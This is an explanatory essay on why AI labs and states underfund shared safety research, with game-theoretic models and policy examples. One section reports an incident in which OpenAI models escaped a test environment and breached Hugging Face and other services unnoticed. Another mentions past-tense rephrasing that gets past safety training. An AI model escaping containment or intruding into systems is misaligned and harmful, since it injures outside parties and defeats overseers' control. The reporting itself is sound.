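# Free-riding on AI safety research: why labs and states contribute unequally, and how the cost of a shared safety commons could be divided

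## What a safety commons is, and the steps from research to safer systems

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for danger and prevent their misuse. Companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit groups do this research, and much of what they learn is useful to anyone who builds AI. A safety commons is the collection of findings, tools, tests and incident data that all developers may use. Its most important contributors and users are the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) and the states that fund, host or regulate them.

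A safety finding costs money to produce but almost nothing to copy, so a lab or a state may prefer to let others pay for it. This is free-riding, or benefiting from what others pay for while paying little or nothing. Tim Juvshik, a philosopher at Clemson University, used a city subway as an example in a 2023 essay on AI. Every resident gains from having a subway. Each gains a little more by leaving the fares and taxes to others, as long as enough of them pay to keep the subway from disappearing.

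*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applied the same reasoning to AI safety. It was published in March 2025 by the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with sixteen authors from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere. The paper argues that a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, and that because other companies and countries can count on receiving the rest, total investment ends up below what would be best for all of them. The paper is conceptual. It draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health, and does not measure what anyone spends.

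### Four pieces of safety research

Inoculation prompting is an alignment method, meaning a way of getting a model to behave as its makers intend. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Two 2025 papers introduced the method, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes it. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction telling the model that it writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and harmless. The training ties the bad behaviour to that instruction, so less of the behaviour appears when the developer later leaves the instruction out.

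An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a set of tasks can measure whether a model could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

One example of a misuse safeguard is a filter outside the language model that blocks questions about bioweapons. The example comes from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

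An incident report documents harm caused by developing or deploying AI so that others can learn from it. Suppose that users get past the bioweapons filter by phrasing their questions in the past tense, and one of them uses the answers to cause harm. The lab would report what the users typed, why the filter missed it and what fixed the problem. This example is hypothetical, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

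### Public goods, club goods and secrets

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can keep out people who have not paid. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, a definition that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment of whether AI systems could qualify, classes knowledge as a public good, along with street lighting and national defence.

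| | The provider can exclude others | The provider cannot exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **One user's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve; the chips and staff that run one lab's bioweapons filter | Common good: ocean fish stocks; a published evaluation that loses value as developers train on its questions |
| **One user's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a satellite network; evaluation questions or incident details that labs pass only to fellow members | Public good: a stable climate; inoculation prompting, a published filter design, a public incident report |

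Inoculation prompting shows how a published method works as a public good. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* retested it on three openly available models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared its own technique with inoculation prompting and found that the older method did better on cases close to the training data and about equally well on others. Neither use took anything away from the inventors, who had no way to prevent it.

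If the inventors had told only the members of an association of labs, the same method would have been a club good, because one member's use would not have limited another's and outsiders could not have used it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already gives labs a venue for this kind of exchange.

A method that one lab keeps secret is neither a public good nor a club good, because nobody shares it. It also differs from ordinary private property, because a second lab could use it without leaving the first with any less of it. Secrecy therefore withholds a benefit that would cost almost nothing to pass on. The lab may still lose commercially by sharing, and the forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research* lists the fear of giving competitors a free capability boost among the reasons for silence.

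Whether a finding is a public good depends largely on what its owner does with it. Publishing an evaluation's questions can make the test less useful, because a developer that trains on them can raise its score without making its model any safer, which leaves everyone else with a worse test. The Singapore participants therefore wanted test materials kept secure, which makes them a club good rather than a public good.

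### Safety knowledge and safe systems

A developer that has read about inoculation prompting still has to apply it before its own model becomes safer. It must choose a prompt wording that suits its data, retrain the model, test the result and monitor the system in use, all with its own staff and chips.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how much this remaining work matters. It studied fine-tuned models that tended to identify themselves as Hitler. With one inoculation instruction, the models gave misaligned answers in 6% of cases, compared with 11% without it. A different instruction lowered the rate to 2%. With that second instruction, however, the rate rose to 13% under some test prompts, and when the researchers put the instruction back in, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. A lab that tested only without those prompts would have thought the second instruction was clearly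 better.

Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish the knowledge that safety research produces, which often has the characteristics of a public good, from the computing power, money and specialists behind it, which are rival and excludable. They also treat the protection that safe systems give to the whole world as a public good, comparable to clean air. To turn the knowledge into protection, each developer must still do private work that publishing cannot do for it. Published knowledge has not made practice uniform so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that risk management still varies greatly among the leading companies.

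### Too little supply

Most safety knowledge can be shared without being used up. This makes it different from a shared pasture, the usual example of a commons. Each herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so together the herders overgraze the pasture unless use is limited. Limiting the use of most safety knowledge would be harmful, because a lab that applies a rival's published method takes nothing away, and everyone should want it to do so. The problem arises earlier, when labs and states decide what to spend on research and each hopes that another will do the work.

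The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest less in finding ideas than society would prefer, because others can copy those ideas. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for labs to release small "analog" versions of their models, applies this argument to AI safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more guarded. It leaves open how much safety research is primary research, the sort that typically benefits many others, but expresses a strong suspicion that the exploratory part is undersupplied. These arguments about incentives don't measure the shortfall, but a formal model can at least be used to show what it depends on.

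Copying by rivals is only one reason for underinvestment. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither built nor bought it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out with the example of fake intimate images, so even a lab with no rivals would have too little reason to invest. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the same imbalance in preparing for cases where prevention fails. The benefits spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity. An agreement among labs to split research costs would deal with the copying but do much less about harm to outsiders. Addressing that harm requires someone to make the labs pay or to provide public money.

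Blomquist and colleagues worry that their own framing could weaken accountability. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few labs and states with the most power over it may find it easier to avoid theirs. Distinguishing safety knowledge from the safety of each system answers much of this worry, since a joint research fund need not relieve any developer of the duty to make its own systems safe. A lab could still cite its contribution as proof of good conduct. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety research and capability research overlap, so sharing safety research may spread capability research too.

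Their remaining reservation is about fairness between countries, which they compare to a complaint raised in climate negotiations. States that mainly use AI made elsewhere may see safety requirements as rules written by richer states that slow their development. Climate negotiators responded to the similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Applied to research, that principle would mean unequal cost shares, where a cost share is the part of a jointly funded budget that one contributor pays.

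The paper also suggests that calling safety research a "public good" might itself discourage companies from investing in it, if they are expected to pay for the research and then give away whatever they find.

### From payment to use

Between the money and a safer system lie five steps:

1. Someone pays for the research, whether a lab, a government or a foundation.
2. Someone finds something useful, which may be a new method or a flaw in an old one.
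3. The finder discloses it, to everybody or to a circle of members.
4. Other developers absorb it, meaning that they understand it, reproduce it and adapt it to their own models.
5. Those developers put it to use in deployed systems, in time for it to matter.

Inoculation prompting has passed the first three steps. The later experiments count as absorption, at least by researchers, but they do not show whether any company's product relies on the method.

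Losses at successive steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers disclose half of their useful findings, a given rival lab absorbs half of those, and half of what it absorbs reaches its products in time. Then one useful finding in eight protects that rival's users. Doubling the research budget might double that number of findings, but disclosing every useful finding would have the same effect without new research. Free-riding in the strict sense occurs at the first step, funding the research, and a remedy that only raises money does not reduce the losses at later steps.

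In the fifth step, "in time" refers to the endgame, the last period before AI systems become powerful enough that a safety failure could not be reversed. Blomquist and colleagues likewise warn that the window for correction may shrink or disappear once advanced systems are in use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a more exact version. He models a "takeoff period" that runs from AI systems able to automate coding to systems that outdo top human experts, and that lasts 18 months if nobody slows it. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control that is "absorbing", meaning that it can never be undone. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the danger in every later month, so knowledge acquired early protects more of the period. Gan presents the numbers as a conditional scenario built on risk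 judgments, not as a forecast.

A simpler calculation, again with illustrative figures, shows how delay reduces the benefit of a shared method. Suppose the endgame lasts 18 months, every month is equally dangerous, and the method halves the danger wherever a developer uses it. A developer that adopts the method after three months removes about 42% of its total danger over the period, while one that adopts it after fifteen months removes about 8%. In Gan's model the danger rises with capability, so the last months count for more and the late adopter would remove somewhat more than 8%. Early adoption is not always possible, since some safety research may have to wait until the endgame systems exist.

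Nobody can predict when the endgame will begin, and that uncertainty may reduce contributions. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players did not know where the threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

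## Why each lab pays for less safety research than the group needs

Uncertainty about the endgame lowers contributions, but even labs that know exactly what safety research is worth to them fund too little of it when each decides alone. A model with two labs shows why, and how much the shortfall depends on the spillover, which is the share of one lab's research benefit that reaches other labs without payment.

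### Two labs and one stock of research

Lab A and lab B each decide how much to spend on safety research. All the figures in this model are illustrative. If A spends g_A and B spends g_B, the research that A can use is

e_A = g_A + b·g_B

where b is the spillover. At b = 0 nothing that B learns helps A, and at b = 1 all of it does. B's usable research is e_B = g_B + b·g_A. Each lab's payoff is

2·v·√e − g

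The number v is how much the lab itself gains from safer systems. Lab A has the larger business and more to lose, so its v is 10, while B's is 6. The square root gives research diminishing returns, so the hundredth unit helps less than the first.

One more unit of usable research adds v/√e to a lab's benefit, and a unit of spending costs 1. A lab therefore keeps spending until v/√e falls to 1, at e = v². So A wants 100 units of usable research and B wants 36, regardless of who pays for them.

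With no spillover, A spends 100 and B spends 36. At b = 0.2, each lab benefits from a fifth of the other's spending and cuts its own to match. Solving g_A + 0.2·g_B = 100 and g_B + 0.2·g_A = 36 gives about 96.7 for A and 16.7 for B. Once b reaches 0.36, A's spending gives B all 36 units it wants, so B spends nothing and A pays for its full 100. This happens at both b = 0.5, where B gets 50 free units, and b = 1.

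A unit of A's research is worth v_A/√e_A to A and b·v_B/√e_B to B, and the same holds for B's research with the letters swapped. To maximise the sum of their payoffs, each lab should spend until the two values of its research add up to 1. Solving the two conditions gives total spending of 136·(1 + b), which is 136 with no spillover and 163 at b = 0.2.

At b = 0.5 that formula gives a negative amount of research for B, so the best feasible plan is for A to do all of it. The joint payoff is then 20·√g_A + 12·√(0.5·g_A) − g_A, which peaks when A spends about 203. At b = 1 it makes no difference which lab does the research. The joint payoff is 32·√g − g, where g is the total spending, and it peaks when g is 256.

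| Spillover b | A chooses | B chooses | Total the labs choose | Total that maximises joint payoff | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 136 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96.7 | 16.7 | 113 | 163 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 203 | 49% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 256 | 39% |

As research becomes easier to share, the labs should fund more of it, but they actually fund less. At b = 0.5, B does no research, and it would do none under the best plan either. The whole shortfall there comes from A, which stops at 100 because it ignores the benefit to B. B would do better to help pay for A's research than to run a small programme of its own. At b = 1, A's payoff would be only 64 if it paid for the whole 256 itself, compared with 100 if it stopped at the amount it prefers.

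Sharing raises the labs' combined payoff even when B pays nothing. The total is 136 with no spillover and 220 with full spillover, against a possible 256. B gets 120 of the 220 and A gets 100. A may well resent this, but it is no worse off than when nobody shared anything. That last result depends on leaving commercial rivalry out of the model. If a safer B takes customers from A, then A has a motive for secrecy.

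The model also lets labs buy research in small amounts, but many projects need a large payment before they produce anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists fixed, upfront costs alongside spillovers as a cause of undersupply. Suppose a project costs 150 and is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. Funding it would leave the labs better off by 10 in total, but neither will fund it alone, so they get no research at all rather than slightly too little.

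### Racing is a different problem

The two-lab model leaves out time pressure. A lab in a race may cut safety because precautions slow it down and a rival might finish first, which is unrelated to who pays for research. The standard model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams. (This e is unrelated to usable research in the two-lab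 model.) At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s·e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(e·n), and if that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

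Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Still with two teams and full enmity, but with μ = 2 so that skill matters more than corner-cutting, their formulas give no risk when the teams know nobody's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This isn't a general argument for secrecy, because public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. But it is a problem for a safety commons, because labs that pool their evaluation results also show each other how close the race is.

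Racing and free-riding are separate problems, since either can persist without the other. If every safety method were free and already known to all labs, free-riding on research would end because there would be nothing left to pay for, but racing teams would still skip the precautions. If the labs instead didn't care who finished first, the race would end, but lab B in the two-lab model would still pay nothing. Merging all the labs would remove both problems, and Armstrong and colleagues list merging teams among the helpful interventions, but most other remedies work on only one.

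This matters for proposals such as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Joint research could help indirectly, by building trust or making precautions cheaper, but it doesn't by itself change what a lab gains from finishing first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an everyday version of that gain, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

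*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the extra risk of catastrophe when labs race instead of following a common rule. It attributes about 92% of that extra risk to the contest and the rest to each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. The model also suggests that funding safety research may not be enough by itself. When the labs devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, they raise the share going to AI research from 50% to 75%, the most the model allows, which offsets part of the safety gain.

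The 92% is about speed, though, because each lab in the model chooses only how fast to go, with its safety spending fixed. The paper notes that labs free to change this spending would move some of their other computing power into safety. The 92% therefore can't show how much of a shortfall in safety research comes from racing.

### A model provider and the firms that build on it

The two labs discussed so far are rivals that sell similar products. In much of the AI industry, however, one company trains a model and others build products on it. Those companies receive the first company's safety work through the model itself rather than through published papers.

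*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service and suffer when it gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and decides how much to sell. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider's training benefits every firm, but each training example helps a firm less than one of its own would, because the firm's data fits its task better.

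A firm in this model behaves much like lab B. It has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the provider has supplied, so the more training the provider does, the less the firm does. If the provider does enough, the firms do none. But the provider may train less than would maximise the industry's profits, because it gains from safety only through the fees it can charge, and bargaining leaves part of the value with the firms. The firms as a group would be willing to pay for more training, but they never do because each negotiates separately.

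Competition among the firms pushes the other way. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because Tsoy models a situation in which an unsafe product costs its seller money in ordinary business and nobody wins a prize for being first. Even there, stronger competition can lower total safety investment by reducing the profits that fund it. The model also deliberately excludes catastrophic risk. It covers toxic replies and unqualified advice, which customers can notice and punish, so its finding that competition increases safety investment applies least to catastrophic failures, which worry people most.

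*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain with one general-purpose developer (the "generalist") and one firm that adapts its model (the "specialist"). Both can add safety, at a cost that rises with the square of what each adds, and they share the revenue that safety brings in. In the paper's simplest case, the product ends up with a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, but only 0.49 when a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49.

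If the two share revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875 without a rule. With the rule, the generalist knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it free-rides, adding nothing and earning 0.245. The specialist adds the full 0.49 and keeps about 0.005, just enough to stop it from dropping out.

Regulating both the generalist and the specialist can work much better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise the product's level to 1, safety doubles and, with the same equal split, each earns 0.25. Both prefer this to no regulation, but they couldn't have achieved it through a verbal agreement, because the specialist would do better by stopping short when its turn came. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device.

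It is less certain that weak rules backfire. In Tsoy's model, a floor below what firms already do changes nothing, and a higher floor never reduces any firm's investment. He attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost formula and the fact that it doesn't directly model competition and bargaining. Still, anyone designing a joint research fund should probably keep the 0.49 case in mind, since one lab's promise to cover any gap gives the others a reason to contribute less.

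### Reasons labs do pay

All of these models allow for some safety spending, and real labs have several motives for it. The most ordinary is that customers want products that work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, starts from the standard economic view that buyers pay less for unsafe products and that accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation. On this view, if buyers and sellers had perfect information and markets worked well, companies would invest the right amount in safety without any agreement.

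They then explain why AI is likely to fall short of this. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model any more than airline passengers can judge flight software, and waiting for failures to appear is a bad plan if one could be irreversible. The developer may not understand its own system well enough to know what to fix. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to disasters that would cost more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some harms are delayed or hard to trace to their source, so customers can't hold them against anyone in particular.

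The customer motive is strong for some research and weak for other research. A lab has a strong commercial reason to find out why its model refuses harmless requests or invents sources, because users notice both. It has much less commercial reason to study whether a future model might deceive its overseers. In the two-lab model, v would be high for the first kind of work and low for the second. A lab can also keep much of the benefit of the first kind for itself by building the results into its own product, which lowers b.

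Staff are a second reason labs spend on safety research. Askell and colleagues point out that companies are made up of people who care what their products do, as employees of technology companies have shown. They treat a company that cares only about profit as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as if they were like this may help make them so. Many researchers also want to publish, both for their careers and because they think the work matters. A lab that wants to hire them may have to let them publish, and may get some of its safety research more cheaply as a result. But the wish to publish mainly affects what happens to findings once they exist. It raises the spillover, and in the two-lab model a higher spillover without a higher v widens the gap between what labs spend and what they should.

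Labs also fear that one lab's accident will hurt the whole industry. A client whose chatbot does something alarming may conclude that AI in general is unsafe, and governments may respond with rules for every lab. This gives a lab good reason to share its safety findings with competitors, since it suffers if they fail. It gives a lab less reason to spend its own money on safety, because other labs bear part of the damage from its failures. Labs that share a reputation could therefore exchange findings freely and still invest too little in safety research.

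### What the Hugging Face break-in cost other labs

An incident in July 2026 offers a partial test of that fear. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, and a few days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to test their hacking abilities. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's employees didn't know for several days.

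OpenAI bore the costs that have a dollar estimate. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the company used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate the hack, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Some of that may have come from the existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". All this happened while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

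Hugging Face had to patch its systems, replace the stolen credentials and bring in outside specialists, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). By late July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. The breaches imposed costs on outsiders, but none of the known victims was described as a rival frontier lab.

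The break-in affected OpenAI's rivals less directly. Forlini writes that Anthropic responded by searching its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models doing the same sort of thing. The search took some resources, though it presumably also benefited Anthropic. Other companies had to defend themselves politically. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that firms including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's closed models were behind the break-in, so these firms were opposing a ban prompted by another company's accident with a different kind of product.

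The attack also led to criticism of safety restrictions. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with a commercial frontier model, but the model's safeguards blocked the questions because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, which gained publicity as a result. David Sacks, an adviser to the US president, then argued that safety restrictions were putting American models at a disadvantage, ETV Bharat reports. A lab with careful safeguards could thus face pressure to loosen them because of a rival's failure.

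So an accident at one lab affects the others, but unevenly, and some may gain. These accounts include no estimate of rivals' losses, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of such losses should raise any lab's safety budget.

The incident is also poor evidence that labs do too little safety research. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, OpenAI failed to use a known precaution, and a larger safety commons wouldn't have changed that.

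### Do private and collective interests really diverge?

Some critics doubt that competition pulls AI development far from what would be best for everyone, though they accept that a small lead can decide whether a lab makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. They argue that the people who build AI already have reason to be careful, because they would receive a large share of its benefits and would suffer from a catastrophe along with the rest of the world. They add that export controls and tariffs create the opposite imbalance by slowing development, since the politicians who impose them get the credit while the whole world shares the harm from the delay.

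Defenders of the collective-action view answer that each lab considers only the risk it adds. If a rival is going to take a 10% risk of disaster anyway, a lab that takes an 11% risk to get ahead counts only the extra percentage point against the full advantage of leading. Every lab can reason this way, including labs whose leaders think the total risk is far too high and would like to spend a year or two on safety testing if the others waited too.

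The argument is mostly about the pace of development, and the critics' case is weaker when the subject is paying for research. The two-lab model shows what it turns on. If B's stake were 1 rather than 6, with full spillover, the labs would spend 100 where 121 would be best. One lab would hold nearly all the stakes and would come close to the right amount out of self-interest, just as the critics say. With five labs that each had a stake of 10, total spending would still be 100, but the best total would be 2,500. The number of labs with a serious stake therefore matters a great deal, and so does the spillover, since with none the divergence among the labs disappears altogether. (Harm to people outside the labs would add to it in every case.)

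Labs that felt trapped in a bad equilibrium would be expected to ask for rules that bind everybody. Laufer and colleagues observe that firms do openly call for regulation, and their model gives an innocent explanation, in which both players would give something up for a way to bind themselves and each other. This evidence is suggestive at most, since a company may also welcome rules because its smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

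### What makes cooperation more likely

Even if the interests do diverge, labs may still cooperate under some conditions. Askell and colleagues treat each company as choosing whether to cooperate, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or to defect. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. A company cooperates if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. Five factors affect this decision, and the table illustrates them with hypothetical examples about safety research.

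| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects the other to cooperate | B has paid its part of earlier joint projects on time |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | All labs need the same costly evaluation |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little if it cooperates alone | A pays in instalments and can stop if B doesn't pay |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little by exploiting the other | Customers avoid a lab that skipped its safety work |
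| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | An accident anywhere brings strict rules for everyone |

Whether trust between labs leads them to cooperate can depend on whether customers punish defection. Suppose each lab gets 8 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does, while a lab that defects alone gets 10 and leaves the cooperator with 2. Defecting is then the better choice however much the labs trust each other. But if customers punish a lone defector, so that it gets 6 instead of 10, cooperating is better for any lab that sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will cooperate.

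Askell and colleagues expect close competition between the leading labs to make the problem worse, because the gain from defecting is largest when the race is tight. Repeated interaction helps, because it lets labs build trust and retaliate against defection. But trust can also keep falling, as one lab's visible suspicion gives the other reason to be suspicious too. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about how far interests conflict, collaborating on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

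They acknowledge that their analysis assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which isn't always true, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Real companies also cooperate to varying degrees, and may defect unintentionally because they didn't foresee the consequences of a small safety budget. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping its word. Joint research has an advantage here over promises to develop carefully, because a lab can check that its rival's payment has arrived far more easily than it can check how cautious the rival is in private.

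## When one strong contributor is enough and when the weakest decides

Even when rivals can easily check a payment, how much good it does depends on who spends it. The two-lab model added contributions, so with full spillover a unit of research from B was worth as much as a unit from A. Contributions to many shared goods, including some safety work, don't add up this way.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

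In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining contributions to a public good. Under the sum rule, the total of all contributions counts. Under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest.

Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives international examples. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up wherever they take place. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good. An American charity paid for the research behind two vaccines that countries around the world now use. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that still has the disease can undo everyone else's work.

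Suppose three labs contribute 9, 5 and 1 units of effort, and a funder can give three more units to one of them.

| Rule | Level now | If the lab at 9 gets the 3 units | If the lab at 5 gets them | If the lab at 1 gets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Best shot | 9 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under the weakest-link rule, a fourth unit would raise the smallest effort to 5. After that, the funder would have to raise two labs' efforts at once to gain anything.

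The rules also change how tempting it is to free-ride. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models people who jointly keep a computer system running. Under the sum and best-shot rules, whoever gains most per unit of cost does all the work and the others do none, much as lab B did at high spillover. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on a partner's extra effort, so each matches the other's effort up to the point where doing more isn't worthwhile. If they all have the same stakes and costs, they can settle on the level that is best for the group, however many they are. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, and its experimental results strongly confirmed this.

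Weakest-link goods can still be underprovided. A lab that expects the others to do nothing has no reason to contribute, so the whole group may contribute nothing. When stakes differ, the member with the least at stake sets the level for everyone. Adding members makes this worse in Varian's model, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. A lab can counter low expectations by publicly committing, before the others choose, to the highest level they are willing to match.

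### Which rule fits which kind of safety work

Discovering a method is close to best-shot. Once one team had worked out inoculation prompting, a second team that found the same thing added little beyond confirmation. During the search, however, the teams' efforts partly add up. If three teams try different ideas and each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%.

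For test coverage and incident data, the shared benefit is closer to the sum of what each lab contributes. Suppose two labs each test their models against 60 of the 100 known ways of getting past a bioweapons filter. They can cover all 100 if they divide the list, but if they choose the same 60, the second lab's results add almost nothing. Incident reports also add up, as long as different labs run into different failures.

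Adopting safeguards is close to a weakest-link problem when a failure anywhere could harm everyone, because an excellent safeguard at one lab doesn't make a rival's system safe. This dependence on others can also discourage careful labs and countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may find safety measures harder to justify if they think others aren't adopting comparable ones.

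AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to "friendly AI", meaning superintelligent AI that is safe and used to benefit humanity. The group classed the technical problems, such as giving an AI the right values and keeping control of it, as "single best effort" problems, like defence against asteroids. Some countries would often gain from solving such a problem alone, so the group expected a substantial attempt if governments led development and there was no race.

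The greater concern in the essay is "mutual restraint", Barrett's category for goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. Countries that could build superintelligence would have to refrain from capturing its benefits for themselves. If they doubted one another's restraint, they might race and put speed ahead of safety. In Barrett's table, mutual restraint is hard to enforce but requires no financing. A joint research fund therefore couldn't secure it, and AI Impacts looks instead to treaties and to a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

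The comparison with asteroids is too generous to safety research, even without a race. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone at once. A country that solves the control problem and publishes the answer protects nobody until developers apply it. (The essay also assumes that governments lead, which it acknowledged was not the case when it appeared.)

### Three developers and one catastrophe

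Suppose that two careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless developer has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 88.2%, so the joint risk is 11.8%. Making both careful developers perfectly safe would reduce the joint risk only to 10%, while bringing the careless one down to 1% would reduce it to 3.0%.

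The benefit of a new safety method depends in the same way on who adopts it. If the method halves the risk from any developer that uses it, the joint risk falls from 11.8% to 10.9% when only the two careful developers adopt it, and to 6.9% when only the careless one does.

This isn't a pure weakest-link case, though. Taking one percentage point off a careful developer's risk lowers the joint risk by about 0.89 points, nearly as much as the 0.98 points from taking one off the careless developer's. The careless developer matters more because it has far more risk to remove, and probably because its first few points are easier to remove. Its 10% risk reduces the value of a careful developer's precautions by only a tenth. If its risk were 90%, it would reduce that value by nine-tenths, and the strict weakest-link rule would be a fair approximation.

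The example assumes that the three risks are independent, that they don't change in response to one another, and that a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. Independence is doubtful, because developers use similar methods and could share a flaw. If the careful developers failed only in situations where the careless one failed too, the joint risk would be 10%, and making the careful developers perfectly safe would not lower it. Bringing the careless developer down to 1% could cut the joint risk to as little as 1%.

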